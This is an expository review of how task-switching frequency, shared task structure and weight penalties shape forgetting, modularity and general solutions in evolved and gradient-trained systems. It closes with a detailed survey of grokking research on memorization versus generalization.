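| Learning rate η | Steps per task n | Swing s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.05 |

With 1,000 steps per task at the higher learning rate, the weight fully re-adapts after every switch. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 nearly stops this back-and-forth, as smaller mutations did in the Rago model. The weight then stays close to where it would settle if every step mixed the two tasks.

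However, the weight settles at w = 0, which is wrong for both tasks. A system that changes little on each task averages over its tasks, and the average is a general solution only if the system can represent one. Rago's organisms had a cue and a line that fitted all ten environments, but the single weight has no cue and no value that fits both tasks.

*Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina, 2023) reports the same kind of compromise in simulated foragers that learned food values from experience while those values switched between two sets. As switching became more frequent, the foragers first evolved to learn faster. Beyond a certain frequency they evolved to learn more slowly, and finally not at all, and stayed midway between the two sets. Rago's organisms did not face this problem at K = 0.1, because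 they responded instantly.

*Understanding and Embracing Imperfection in Physical Learning Networks* (2025) reports a curve like the one for s, measured in an electronic circuit that learns by adjusting itself. When the researchers alternated two tasks, the error was constant for short alternation periods, rose with the period in a middle range, and levelled off for long periods. An ideal simulated network would have found a solution with zero error, and the period would have affected only its path to that solution.

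A solution shared by all the tasks is stable because every task's gradient vanishes there, as *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) shows. Training on any one task then doesn't systematically push the weights away from it. This corresponds to the case in the Rago model where plasticity has no downside. Weight decay can bring the downside back, because it keeps shrinking weights that the current task doesn't need. A long enough stretch on one task could then erase weights that matter only for the others.

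### Blocked training and forgetting

Shuffled training mixes the tasks, so each training step usually reflects several of them, as in a fine-grained environment. Blocked training presents one task after another, as in a coarse-grained environment. Its typical failure is catastrophic forgetting, described by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen in 1989, in which learning a new task overwrites the weights that an earlier one relied on. A network that forgets and relearns with every block behaves like Rago's populations when they tracked their environment.

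*The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) compares shuffled and blocked training on six pairs of training sets with matched amounts of data. Shuffling gave better total performance in all six, whichever skill came first in the blocked version. About 76% of the difference was in the skill that later training overwrote, so testing only the skill trained last would have missed most of the effect.

A model can retain several tasks without learning a general solution. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) describes models trained on two tasks, each with a different kind of question about a different type of scene. After supervised training on one task and then the other, the model quickly got worse at the first, but supervised training on both together preserved both. A model trained on one task and then the other by reinforcement learning also retained both abilities,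 apart from some trouble with the answer format. However, it could not answer the first task's kind of question about the second task's type of scene.

Few experiments vary the length of the blocks directly. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) did so on three simple control problems, such as balancing a pole. Each new task added a fixed random offset to the network's observations and lasted 50, 200 or 400 of the 4,000 generations. Averaged over gradient-based and evolutionary methods, forgetting grew with task length on all three problems. On two of them, longer tasks hardly changed performance at the end of each task, so the extra training mostly made networks forget more. These results agree with the Rago model.

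Another of their experiments fits the Rago model less well. They varied the number of gradient steps per task over a 32-fold range for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, while keeping the amount of data fixed. In seven of nine settings, fewer steps reduced forgetting and learning by nearly the same amount, so the amount retained barely changed. The Rago model would predict that small steps eventually build up a policy that works for all the tasks. But the networks received no signal telling them which task was current, and a run contained only 20 tasks, whereas Rago's slowly evolving populations went through their environments many times.

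The size of each change matters as well as its timing. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, networks that switched abruptly between tasks became markedly less accurate after 12 tasks in one setting and 20 in another. Splitting each switch into two steps only partly prevented this decline, which was caused by loss of plasticity rather than forgetting.

### When longer blocks help

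The clearest disagreement with the Rago model comes from Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*. Their network contains two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, and two adjustable gates, c₁ and c₂, that determine how much each matrix contributes to the output:

y = c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x

Gradient descent trained the matrices and the gates together on two alternating tasks, with no signal indicating the current task. The gates learned faster than the matrices, and penalties kept them positive and limited their total size. At first, the network rewrote both matrices after every switch. Later, each matrix specialized in one task, and the network adapted mainly by changing its gates. For the same total amount of training, longer blocks of each task produced more specialization. The network also learned new tasks made by adding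 two old ones much faster than a version without the fast, limited gates. That version kept forgetting and relearning.

One reason is that nothing in the input identifies the task, so a network trained on a random mixture can learn only the average answer, whereas a long block gives it time to infer the task from its errors. The gates also protect the matrices. By the researchers' formula, specialization dips by only about 0.6% midway through a switch at the speeds used in their main simulation, compared with 29% if gates and matrices learned equally fast. The matrices therefore change little once they have specialized, which is close to the condition Rago and colleagues identified.

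This network is flexible in a weaker sense than Rago's organisms, because it still needs feedback and further training after every switch. If its gates were frozen, it would give the same answers whatever the current task. The evidence comes mostly from small linear networks, plus a test in which an image classifier switched between two ways of labelling handwritten digits.

Studies of people have also had mixed results. *Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who mixed their practice scored higher than those who practised in blocks, even 30 days later. Sandbrink and colleagues cite other studies in which people struggled to learn tasks presented in random order.

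### Speed alone is not enough

Kouvaris and colleagues varied the switching interval over a far wider range, from 2 generations to 4 million. They evolved simulated gene networks for 24 million generations towards three target forms from a family of eight, all built from the same parts. Then they started each network from random states to see which forms it tended to produce. This test measures evolvability rather than an organism's response to a cue.

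| Generations between switches | Forms the network produced |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise form that matched none of the targets |
| 40,000 | All three targets and, less often, three new members of the family |
| 2 million | The first two targets |
| 4 million | The first target only |

No switching interval was enough on its own to produce the whole family. With a switch every 20,000 generations, the networks at first improved on both the three targets and the family as a whole, then kept improving on the targets while getting worse on the rest. Adding random noise to the targets delayed this overfitting. A penalty on large connections, similar to weight decay, prevented it but did not produce the full family. A penalty that favoured fewer connections produced the full family at strengths from about 0.15 to 0.35. At 0.4, the penalty was so strong that the networks learned nothing useful.

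A penalty therefore helped the general solution here but hindered it in the Rago model. Penalties favour whichever adequate solution incurs the smallest one. That is a fixed answer when one environment lasts long enough for a population to forget the others. If the system has to retain several targets at once, a few reusable parts can incur a smaller penalty than storing each target separately. Weight decay may likewise favour memorization or a general algorithm, depending on how many tasks the network has to satisfy at once.

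Even with the same switching interval, different problems can lead to different outcomes. In *The variability of evolvability*, Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) evolved gene networks in 105 environments, each alternating between two target patterns. A simple rule generated both patterns row by row from different first rows. Each organism began its development with the first row of the current target as a cue, so an organism that evolved to apply the rule could produce both patterns.

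Compared with constant conditions, variable conditions raised the best fitness in some environments and lowered it in others. Sometimes, after a population adapted to one pattern, almost no mutations helped it adapt to the other. Variability raised average fitness overall, and in the 15 environments examined most closely, it also made organisms more robust to mutations. Petak and colleagues suggest that populations in changing conditions tend to settle on solutions that tolerate small genetic changes. Similarly, Nisioti and colleagues found that in neural networks, methods balanced learning and forgetting better when more of the slightly altered copies of a network could do both the current task and the next one. Whether a solution is kept therefore depends on both how much change it can tolerate and how much change each task brings.

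In two of those 15 environments, populations consistently evolved to use the first row as a cue, and some of the evolved networks also produced the right pattern from first rows they had never encountered. In two others, populations fitted only one pattern at a time but became better at switching through new mutations. Variability raised the best fitness in some environments and lowered it in others. Neither the difficulty of the patterns nor their overlap explained this difference. The rule that generated the patterns had a significant effect on the results, but the choice of first rows did not.

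## What must the varying tasks have in common?

Whether changing tasks produce a general solution depends on how the tasks are related, as well as on how fast they alternate. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) studied this in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, using a model small enough to solve by hand. They wanted to explain why organisms are so often modular, or made of parts that work nearly independently, when simulated evolution usually produces tangled designs. Their explanation is that organisms evolved under modularly varying goals, which change over time but always consist of the same subproblems.

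In the simplest version, four numbers turn two inputs into two outputs:

output 1 = a · (input 1) + b · (input 2)

output 2 = c · (input 1) + d · (input 2)

A goal specifies the outputs that particular inputs should produce. Fitness falls with the squared error and with a small constant ε times the sum of the squares of a, b, c and d. Each of these four numbers changes at a rate equal to the slope of fitness with respect to that number. Mathematically, this is gradient descent with weight decay on a linear network.

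### One goal, many solutions

The first goal is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into the outputs (1, 1). Any numbers with a + b = 1 and c + d = 1 achieve this. One solution is modular because it copies each input to its own output. Another sets both outputs to the average of the inputs.

| Solution | a, b | c, d | Penalty | Outputs for inputs (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | ε | (0, 0) |
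| Copying | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2ε | (1, −1) |

Averaging has the smallest penalty of all the solutions, so training on this goal alone ends with every number at about 1/2. Weight decay moves the system away from the modular solution.

The second goal is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1), which requires a − b = 1 and c − d = −1. On its own, this goal also leads to a non-modular solution, with a and d at 1/2 and b and c at −1/2. But a + b = 1 and a − b = 1 are both true only if a is 1 and b is 0, and the other two conditions likewise require c to be 0 and d to be 1. Copying is therefore the only solution that meets both goals.

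### Why two goals are faster than one

Under the first goal, the sum and the difference of a and b change at very different rates:

rate of change of (a + b) = −4(a + b − 1) − 2ε(a + b)

rate of change of (a − b) = −2ε(a − b)

If ε is 0.01, the sum gets most of the way to its target in about a quarter of a time unit, while the difference takes about 50 units to shrink by a similar proportion. The system therefore reaches some solution quickly and then drifts slowly towards averaging. Under the second goal, the difference moves quickly to 1 and the sum drifts slowly. When the goals alternate, the sum and the difference are each corrected quickly under one of them, so the system settles in a time of order 1 instead of 1/ε.

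Under one goal, the error nearly vanishes within the first time unit and the rest of the time is spent reducing the penalty, so this speed-up doesn't show that varied training reaches a low training loss sooner. Earlier simulations of logic circuits did show something like this, because they counted the generations until a population first found a perfect solution. The speed-up there grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the time needed under a constant goal, so a problem that took 100 times longer had a speed-up about 25 times larger. Kashtan and colleagues point out that their linear model lacks the plateaus and local peaks that make such problems hard.

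### How long each goal can last

The speed-up requires switching goals well before a time of about 1/ε, because otherwise weight decay erases what the system learned from the other goal. The table shows a and b at the end of a period on the first goal, after many switches with ε = 0.01. Copying would give a = 1 and b = 0.

| Time on each goal | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
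| 100 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Long stretches in one environment had the same effect in the Rago model.

At the other extreme, very fast switching amounts to training on the average of the two goals. For a and b, the average loss is

(a − 1)² + b² + ε(a² + b²)

This average loss is lowest at b = 0 and a = 1/(1 + ε), which is almost exactly copying, and it is equally steep in every direction, so no slow drift remains. A shuffled mixture of the two goals has the same average loss and leads to the same answer. The goals don't need equal shares. If the second goal makes up 10% of the mixture, a settles at 0.97, and at 1% it settles at 0.83.

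The modular solution lasts only while the goals keep varying. If training continues on the first goal alone, a falls to about 0.68 after 50 time units and b rises to 0.32. Kashtan and colleagues cite a possible parallel in bacteria. Those in fairly constant surroundings, such as parasites that live inside cells, seem to have less modular metabolic networks than soil bacteria, though the two groups also differ in many other ways.

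### Goals with no common solution

Variation favours whatever solution the goals share, even if that solution isn't modular. If the second goal were instead to turn (1, −1) into (0, 0), averaging would be the only solution to both goals, and alternating between them would lead to it quickly.

With two inputs and one input pattern per goal, some set of numbers always fits both goals, provided the two patterns are not multiples of each other. In larger systems, two goals may have no shared solution. Kashtan and colleagues also studied a system with three inputs, three outputs and two input patterns per goal. Each output then depends on three numbers that must satisfy two conditions, so its solutions form a line in three-dimensional space. The lines for two randomly chosen goals almost never meet. Alternating between such goals leaves the system near the point where the lines come closest, which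 is usually a poor solution to both.

The lines for two goals with the same modules do meet. In one example, the shared modular solution had a penalty of 5ε, compared with 3.7ε for the best solution to the first goal alone. Even when two goals required slightly different modules, the system quickly became modular and then adjusted slightly after each switch. Each goal had to last long enough for that adjustment, but not so long that weight decay undid the modular structure.

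The goals must also differ enough that together they contain N independent input patterns, where N is the number of inputs to the system. With fewer patterns, some combinations of weights don't affect the error on any goal, so only weight decay determines them.

### Goals that share parts

Two tasks can have parts in common even if no single solution fits both. In the earlier simulations, the circuits had four inputs, x, y, w and z, and the first goal was (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z). XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The second goal used OR in place of AND. Under the first goal alone, evolution typically produced a compact, non-modular circuit, in one example with 10 logic gates. When the goals switched every 20 generations, it produced a circuit with 11 gates in three modules, one for each XOR and one to combine their results. After a switch, only the combining module had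 to change.

These two goals require different answers for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so a shuffled mixture would fail if nothing indicated the current goal. The goals have to come one after another, unlike in the linear model. The population evolves a circuit that a few mutations can convert from one goal to the other, not a single circuit that is right for both, so it shows evolvability rather than phenotypic plasticity.

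Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested whether this adaptability extends to new goals. "Facilitated variation" is Kirschner and Gerhart's theory that organisms are built so that random genetic changes are often useful. Parter and colleagues evolved logic circuits, and RNA molecules that had to fold into particular shapes. Some populations had a constant goal, while others had goals that combined the same parts in different ways, for example with EQ (true if its two inputs are equal) replacing one XOR.

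After a switch to a familiar goal, the populations with varied goals often adapted within one generation, through one or two mutations. Populations with a constant goal needed about five times as many mutations and a dozen times as many generations. Varied goals had produced "genetic triggers", positions in the genome where one mutation changes a whole part. In the RNA molecules, such a mutation could turn a closed hairpin into an open loop. In the circuits, mutations in one module also had less effect on the others.

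To test how the two kinds of population adapted to new goals, Parter and colleagues mixed equal numbers of organisms from each and observed whose descendants took over. When the new goal combined familiar parts in a new way, organisms from populations that had evolved under varied goals won about 75% of the contests between circuits and 68% of those between RNA molecules. When one part of the goal was unfamiliar, they won about 70% of the circuit contests, but the RNA populations showed no significant difference. When the circuits faced a randomly chosen goal, the two sides won about equally often.

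A history of varied goals therefore helped only with new goals that had a similar structure. A population can adapt quickly to familiar goals without having learned a shared structure, because some unrelated goals happen to have solutions only a few mutations apart. Populations that alternated between two such goals in effect memorized the switch, so they came to switch quickly but generally adapted very poorly to new goals.

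Varied goals also made these organisms less tolerant of mutations, whereas Petak and colleagues found that variable conditions made their gene networks more tolerant. The adaptability also faded when the goal became constant and each gate above ten slightly reduced a circuit's fitness, with facilitated variation declining within a few tens of generations.

### Modularity without varying goals

A penalty on connections can produce modules even if the goal never changes. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small neural networks that received eight pixels and had to report whether the left and right halves both contained certain patterns. They selected some networks for performance alone and others for performance and short connections. After 25,000 generations, the left and right inputs belonged to separate modules in 56% of the runs with the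 connection penalty and in none of the others.

The modular networks also adapted faster. When the task changed to reporting a pattern in either half, networks evolved with the penalty typically needed 3 generations to solve it, compared with 65 for the others. In the reverse direction, the figures were 12 and about 220. These networks had never experienced a change of goal before, so earlier changes can't explain their adaptability.

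In the matrix model, by contrast, the penalty works against modularity. The difference lies in what each penalty measures. For the first goal of that model, three common penalties rank the two solutions differently:

| Penalty | Averaging | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares (weight decay) | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute values | 2 | 2 |
| Number of connections | 4 | 2 |

Penalizing squared weights favours many small weights over a few large ones, while penalizing the number of connections does the opposite. Clune and colleagues got similar results whether they penalized the number of connections or their length. Kouvaris and colleagues also found this difference between penalties in their experiments.

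However, a preference for few connections isn't enough to find the right ones. Swapping the two inputs also turns (1, 1) into (1, 1) and uses two connections, as copying does. Only the second goal rules out swapping. Clune and colleagues found that the connection penalty increased modularity even on a task that required information from all eight pixels together, so a modular network doesn't prove that its task has separable parts. Combining the penalty with varying goals produced more modularity than either did alone.

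Varying goals also produce modularity less reliably than the first simulations suggested. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail to appear in other types of network. The paper also says it is unclear how to design suitable varying goals for training artificial networks.

### Networks trained by gradient descent

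Experiments with gradient descent suggest that tasks don't need a common solution if the network can switch between solutions. Sandbrink and colleagues made their tasks unrelated by making the correct outputs for different tasks perpendicular, and their network with fast gates still learned a separate matrix for each task. In another test, each new task took some of its outputs from one old task and some from another. With a gate for each output, the network learned these combinations quickly, while a version without penalties on the gates did not.

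An ordinary two-layer linear network with no built-in gates developed them when its second layer learned faster than the first and had a suitable penalty. Without the penalty, the network kept overwriting one task with the next.

In *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) worked out what training tasks must share for a network to solve new combinations of their parts. They used hypernetworks, which are networks that generate another network's weights. Each task had its own weights, formed by adding a few modules from a common pool in different proportions. The learner received examples from each task but no information about which modules the task used.

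Schug and colleagues proved that, under some technical assumptions, a learner that fits the training tasks perfectly can solve every combination of modules if the tasks meet two conditions. Each module must appear in at least one training task, and chains of shared modules must link all the tasks. Suppose there are six modules, and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. Every module appears, but the learner may still fail on a task that combines 1 with 6. The order of units inside a network is arbitrary, so the learner may store modules 1 to 3 with the units in one order and modules 4 to 6 with the units in another. Adding modules from the two groups would then combine weights that belong to different units. Also training on tasks that combine 3 with 4 forces the learner to use the same order for all six modules.

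The learner must also not be too large. If it has at least as many modules as there are training tasks, it can store each task in a separate module without learning what the tasks share. When all the conditions hold, the number of training tasks needed grows only in proportion to the number of modules, even though the number of combinations grows exponentially. In experiments with limited data, hypernetworks generalized to new combinations under these conditions, but networks without a modular design did not.

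*On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that separately learned 14 transformations from one-dimensional visual puzzles. When it then had to apply combinations of them, almost none of its answers were exactly right. The linking condition may explain this failure, since no training task had connected one transformation to another. But applying two transformations in sequence is different from adding modules, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover this case. The hypernetwork did better when it had to infer a single new transformation from examples.

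Varied combinations also matter in image recognition. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that, in basic settings, accuracy was 27% to 95% lower on new combinations of familiar visual concepts than on combinations from training. Training on a sufficiently diverse set of combinations closed the gap, while adding more images of the same combinations did not. If a network represents a combination as the sum of a part for each concept, two combinations per concept value can be enough for perfect generalization. With shapes and colours, for example, each shape would appear in two colours and each colour on two shapes.

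Ordinary networks don't always reuse what their tasks share. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) describes a method for finding which of a trained network's weights a particular function depends on. The researchers applied it to several standard types of network, including transformers. On a task that involved combinations of commands, they found weights that served only certain combinations, so the networks had learned partly separate solutions even though the same rules governed every combination.

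## What does grokking show about the cost of memorizing?

In grokking, a network first stores the answers to its training examples and, much later, switches to using the rule that produces them. Researchers have used this delay to study what memorizing requires in weights and training time.

### The delay and the algorithm behind it

In one of their 2022 experiments, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly every training example right within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalizing before 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to fill in the remaining cells correctly. Its loss on those cells rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall again. The researchers ran this experiment without weight decay to show how late generalization can begin.

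The delay before generalizing depends steeply on the amount of training data. On a table of ways to reorder five objects, the networks always fitted the training data within 1,000 to 10,000 steps. But when they had only 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% lengthened the time to generalize by 40% to 50%. Five such cuts would make it five to eight times as long. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training data and on the blank cells rose almost together.

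Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes once it has generalized. They trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. It learned a version of the "clock" method, which adds angles around a circle. For a frequency k, it scores each candidate answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

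The score is 1 if c is correct, but with a single frequency, the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from 1. The network therefore added the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but if all five frequencies have equal weight, its total is only 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer. When the researchers deleted these five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance, but deleting all the others slightly improved its performance.

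Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could track its growth during training. The network first memorized the training data. The five frequencies then gradually grew stronger, while accuracy on new sums stayed low. That accuracy jumped only after about 10,000 passes over the data, once weight decay had removed the stored answers. The network had therefore learned the general algorithm before its test accuracy rose.

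### Why stored answers need more weight

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains why training replaces one solution with the other. In the paper, a circuit is a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities. Raising the logit of the right answer lowers the training loss, but usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with smaller weights. When two circuits both fit the training data, training strengthens the more efficient one and weakens the other.

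Adding a training example doesn't change the general algorithm, which already gives the right answer. A lookup table has to store the new answer, which increases its sum of squared weights. Suppose that each stored answer adds 0.5 to this sum, and that the general algorithm needs 700 in total. The lookup table then has the larger sum once there are more than 1,400 examples. These numbers are invented, but the theory predicts this pattern.

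| Training examples | Sum of squares for stored answers | Sum of squares for the general algorithm | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 700 | Stored answers |
| 1,400 | 700 | 700 | Equal |
| 3,830 | 1,915 | 700 | General algorithm |

The two penalties are equal at the critical dataset size, here 1,400 examples. Stronger weight decay multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so it doesn't change the critical size. Above that size, the penalty falls mainly on memorizing, whereas most models of plasticity penalize the flexible organism for maintaining its flexibility.

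Varma and colleagues tested this account on addition modulo 113. To measure how large the weights must be for memorizing, they trained networks on random answers, which have no rule to learn. To produce a given logit, these networks needed larger weights when they had more examples to store. Networks that used the general algorithm needed about the same weights at every dataset size. But results varied a lot with the random starting weights, and some memorizing networks needed smaller weights than some general ones for the same logit.

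The theory also predicts that a network will lose the general algorithm if it continues training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table, then continued training them on only part of it. If that part was large enough, the networks still answered the remaining sums correctly. If it was smaller than a fairly sharp threshold, their accuracy on those sums fell almost to zero. The researchers call this "ungrokking" and also found it on several other tasks. As predicted, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy.

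In ungrokking, a network loses its general algorithm when training continues on a smaller dataset, even though all the examples were in the original training data and the algorithm already answers them correctly. The algorithm disappears because a short lookup table can give the same answers with smaller weights. Populations in the Rago model similarly lost their flexibility when the environment stayed the same for too long.

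Near the critical size, training might settle on one circuit or on a mixture, depending on how a circuit's output grows with its weights. If the output is proportional to the weights, halving it cuts their sum of squares to a quarter. At the crossing in the table, where either circuit alone needs 700, two half-strength circuits would need 175 each, or 350 together, so a mixture is better. If the output grows with the cube of the weights, as it can in a three-layer network, halving it cuts the sum of squares only to 63%. The two halves would need 882 together, so one circuit should take over.

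To test whether mixtures occur, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples (12% to 16% of the table), slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six networks ended with intermediate accuracy, including one that answered 83% of new sums correctly. Many others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of passes before generalizing fully. The theory allowed for mixtures but didn't require them, so this result supports it less strongly than ungrokking does.

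The explanation is incomplete in two ways. First, it relies on weight decay, but the division network of Power and colleagues grokked without regularization, although the networks of Nanda and colleagues didn't. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent already has some tendency to find efficient circuits, and that weight decay strengthens it. Second, the explanation assumes, without giving a reason, that networks learn the general algorithm more slowly than they memorize. In a simulation where both circuits were equally quick to learn, the delay before generalization vanished.

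### Time to memorize and time to generalize

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, focus on these learning speeds. They trained small transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime number p, using half of each table, and measured two times in epochs, or passes over the training data:

- The generalization time is the first epoch at which the network gets 99% of the held-out cells right.
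- The memorization time is the first epoch at which a network of the same size gets 99% of its training examples right when both questions and answers are random. The random dataset has as many examples as the real one.

Song and Ye also measured how much the networks could store. A network that guesses evenly among V possible answers lacks log₂V bits of information about each correct answer. They added up how many of these missing bits a trained network supplied, and increased the amount of random data until the total stopped rising. This maximum, the network's capacity, grew by about 0.785 bits for each additional parameter.

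Song and Ye adapted this method from *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), which estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type language models. The networks in the division experiments were much smaller, and their training included strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Either difference could explain some of the gap. Capacity per parameter therefore depends on the kind of network and how it is trained.

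For p = 113, the training set has 6,328 examples with about 6.85 bits each, or 43,300 bits in total. A network needs roughly 55,000 parameters to store that much. Song and Ye found that networks well above this size still generalized without delay, so grokking doesn't begin as soon as a network is large enough to memorize the data.

The result depended on network size. The smallest networks learned neither the training data nor the rule within the time allowed. Medium-sized networks learned the rule before they could have memorized the data, so they showed no delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. Larger networks showed grokking, in which they memorized the data first and generalized later.

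Two formulas fitted to the results describe how the times change with the number of parameters, P:

memorization time ≈ 2.94 · e^(15.5f)

generalization time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.452) · P^(−1.11)

Here f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. For p = 113, the formulas give approximately these times:

| Parameters | Epochs to memorize | Epochs to generalize | Expected result |
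|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 210 | 120 | No delay |
| 240,000 | 100 | 100 | Crossing |
| 400,000 | 25 | 60 | Grokking |

Larger networks memorize and generalize faster, but in this range extra parameters speed up memorizing more. Across ten primes between 97 and 139, the network size at which the two measured times crossed correlated almost perfectly with the size at which grokking began (a rank correlation of 0.988), but grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller. Song and Ye count grokking as consistent only if all ten networks of a given size, trained with different random seeds, show a delay between memorizing and generalizing.

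The formulas also imply an upper limit on the size of networks that grok. In very large networks, memorization time levels off at a few epochs while generalization time keeps falling. For p = 113, the two times cross again at about 5 million parameters, so grokking should occur only between the two crossings. This range narrows as p grows, because there is more to memorize, and disappears at p of about 168. Above that, the formulas predict that no network of any size will consistently grok, because every network that learns the task will generalize before it can memorize.

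The prediction was roughly right. Song and Ye found five cases of consistent grokking at the primes 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. Their 95% interval for the limit was wide, from 149 to 193. Individual networks could still grok above the limit. At p = 199, 30 of 190 runs showed a delay, but never all ten runs at one size.

The exact limit also depends on how one measures memorization. Song and Ye measured training accuracy with dropout active, which understates how well a network has learned its training data. With dropout off, the measured memorization time was 2 to 14 times shorter. Halving the memorization time in their formulas would move the limit from about 168 to about 213. The evidence is therefore stronger for the narrowing range of grokking than for a limit of 168.

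Song and Ye's comparison of learning times helps explain which solution a network finds first, while circuit efficiency explains which one it keeps. In ungrokking, a network that has already learned the general algorithm loses it when training continues on a smaller dataset, so the time needed to learn the algorithm can't explain the loss. Circuit efficiency alone doesn't explain why a small network generalizes at once while a larger one memorizes first. In the terms of the evolutionary models, Song and Ye measure acquisition costs, and Varma and colleagues measure maintenance costs.

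### How data and weight decay change the delay

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how several training choices affect the time to generalize. The experiment covered 384 combinations of task, network width, share of the table used for training, learning rate and weight decay. The networks were simpler than transformers, and learned addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalized within 150,000 steps. For these, the fitted formula was

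time to generalize ∝ width^(−0.27) · data^(−2.04) · (learning rate)^(−0.50) · (weight decay)^(−0.64)

Doubling the data therefore made generalization about four times faster, while doubling the width made it only 1.2 times faster. Each step used the whole training set, so doubling the data also doubled the work per step, but total computation still fell by about half.

The square law can't hold close to the critical dataset size. By Kataria's formula, cutting the training data from 30% to 29% of the table would add only 7% to the time to generalize. Power and colleagues found that a cut of that size in that region added 40% to 50%, though on a different task and with a different kind of network. Kataria tested only four shares of the table, from 30% to 97%, and so would have missed a sharp rise just below 30%.

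There are other reasons for caution. The formula leaves 27% of the variance unexplained, or 18% when it allows the choices to affect one another. It also leaves out the 59 runs that never generalized, so it may understate the effect of whatever kept them from generalizing. Most combinations had only one run. When Kataria repeated ten of them five times each, the times typically varied by about 8% of their average. For one combination they varied by 68%, and one of its five runs didn't generalize.

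Weight decay affected both how fast networks generalized and whether they did so within Kataria's limit of 150,000 training steps. Nearly all did when its strength was 1 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that below a strength of about 1, memorization is stable and networks never move past it. This appears to conflict with Varma and colleagues' finding that weight decay hardly changes the outcome of ungrokking, but they trained each network until it settled. Under Kataria's limit, a network like the one that took nearly a million steps to learn division would have counted as a failure, so weak weight decay may only slow generalization down.

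Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive the delay from how fast weight decay shrinks the weights:

delay ∝ (1 / ηλ) · log(V₁ / V₂)

V₁ is the sum of squared weights when the network has just memorized the data, and V₂ is the same sum after it generalizes. Weight decay removes a fraction ηλ of every weight at each step, so doubling either the learning rate η or the weight decay λ should halve the delay. The ratio V₁/V₂ matters less because the delay grows with its logarithm. In the experiments the ratio ranged from 7.5 to 28.5, and going from the lowest to the highest would lengthen the delay by about two thirds.

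The formula fitted the results from 293 runs well. On a task called sparse parity, where the network's weights grew after it fitted the training data, none of 15 runs showed a delay. The formula fitted Kataria's data less well, since it predicts an exponent of −1 for both learning rate and weight decay. But Kataria measured the total time to generalize, which also includes the time to memorize.

To test whether large weights cause the delay, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, rescaled the weights after every step to keep the weight norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights, at a chosen value. Networks generalized at norms both above and below the one at which they normally would, but the time needed rose exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling for each 10% increase. Large weights therefore delayed generalization without preventing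 it. Circuit efficiency may explain the delay. With larger weights, stored answers can bring the training loss closer to zero, which leaves a weaker slope towards the general algorithm.

This effect changed in networks with LayerNorm, a common component that makes the output less sensitive to the overall size of the weights. The researchers also cite work by Golechha in which networks grokked on images and film reviews while their weight norm was increasing. The weight norm seems to control the timing of grokking only in networks where it also controls the size of the outputs.

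### When more data slows learning

More data usually shortens the delay, but it can also slow learning. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), So, Lee and No trained small transformers to compare two five-letter strings, as biologists do when they align DNA sequences. The network had to produce a table of 36 scores, each calculated from neighbouring scores by a fixed rule, and an answer counted as correct only if every score was right. Networks learned the task in the fewest training steps with an intermediate number of examples, and larger datasets took more steps. Networks multiplying three-digit numbers showed the same slowdown when they wrote out the intermediate steps, but not when they gave the product directly.

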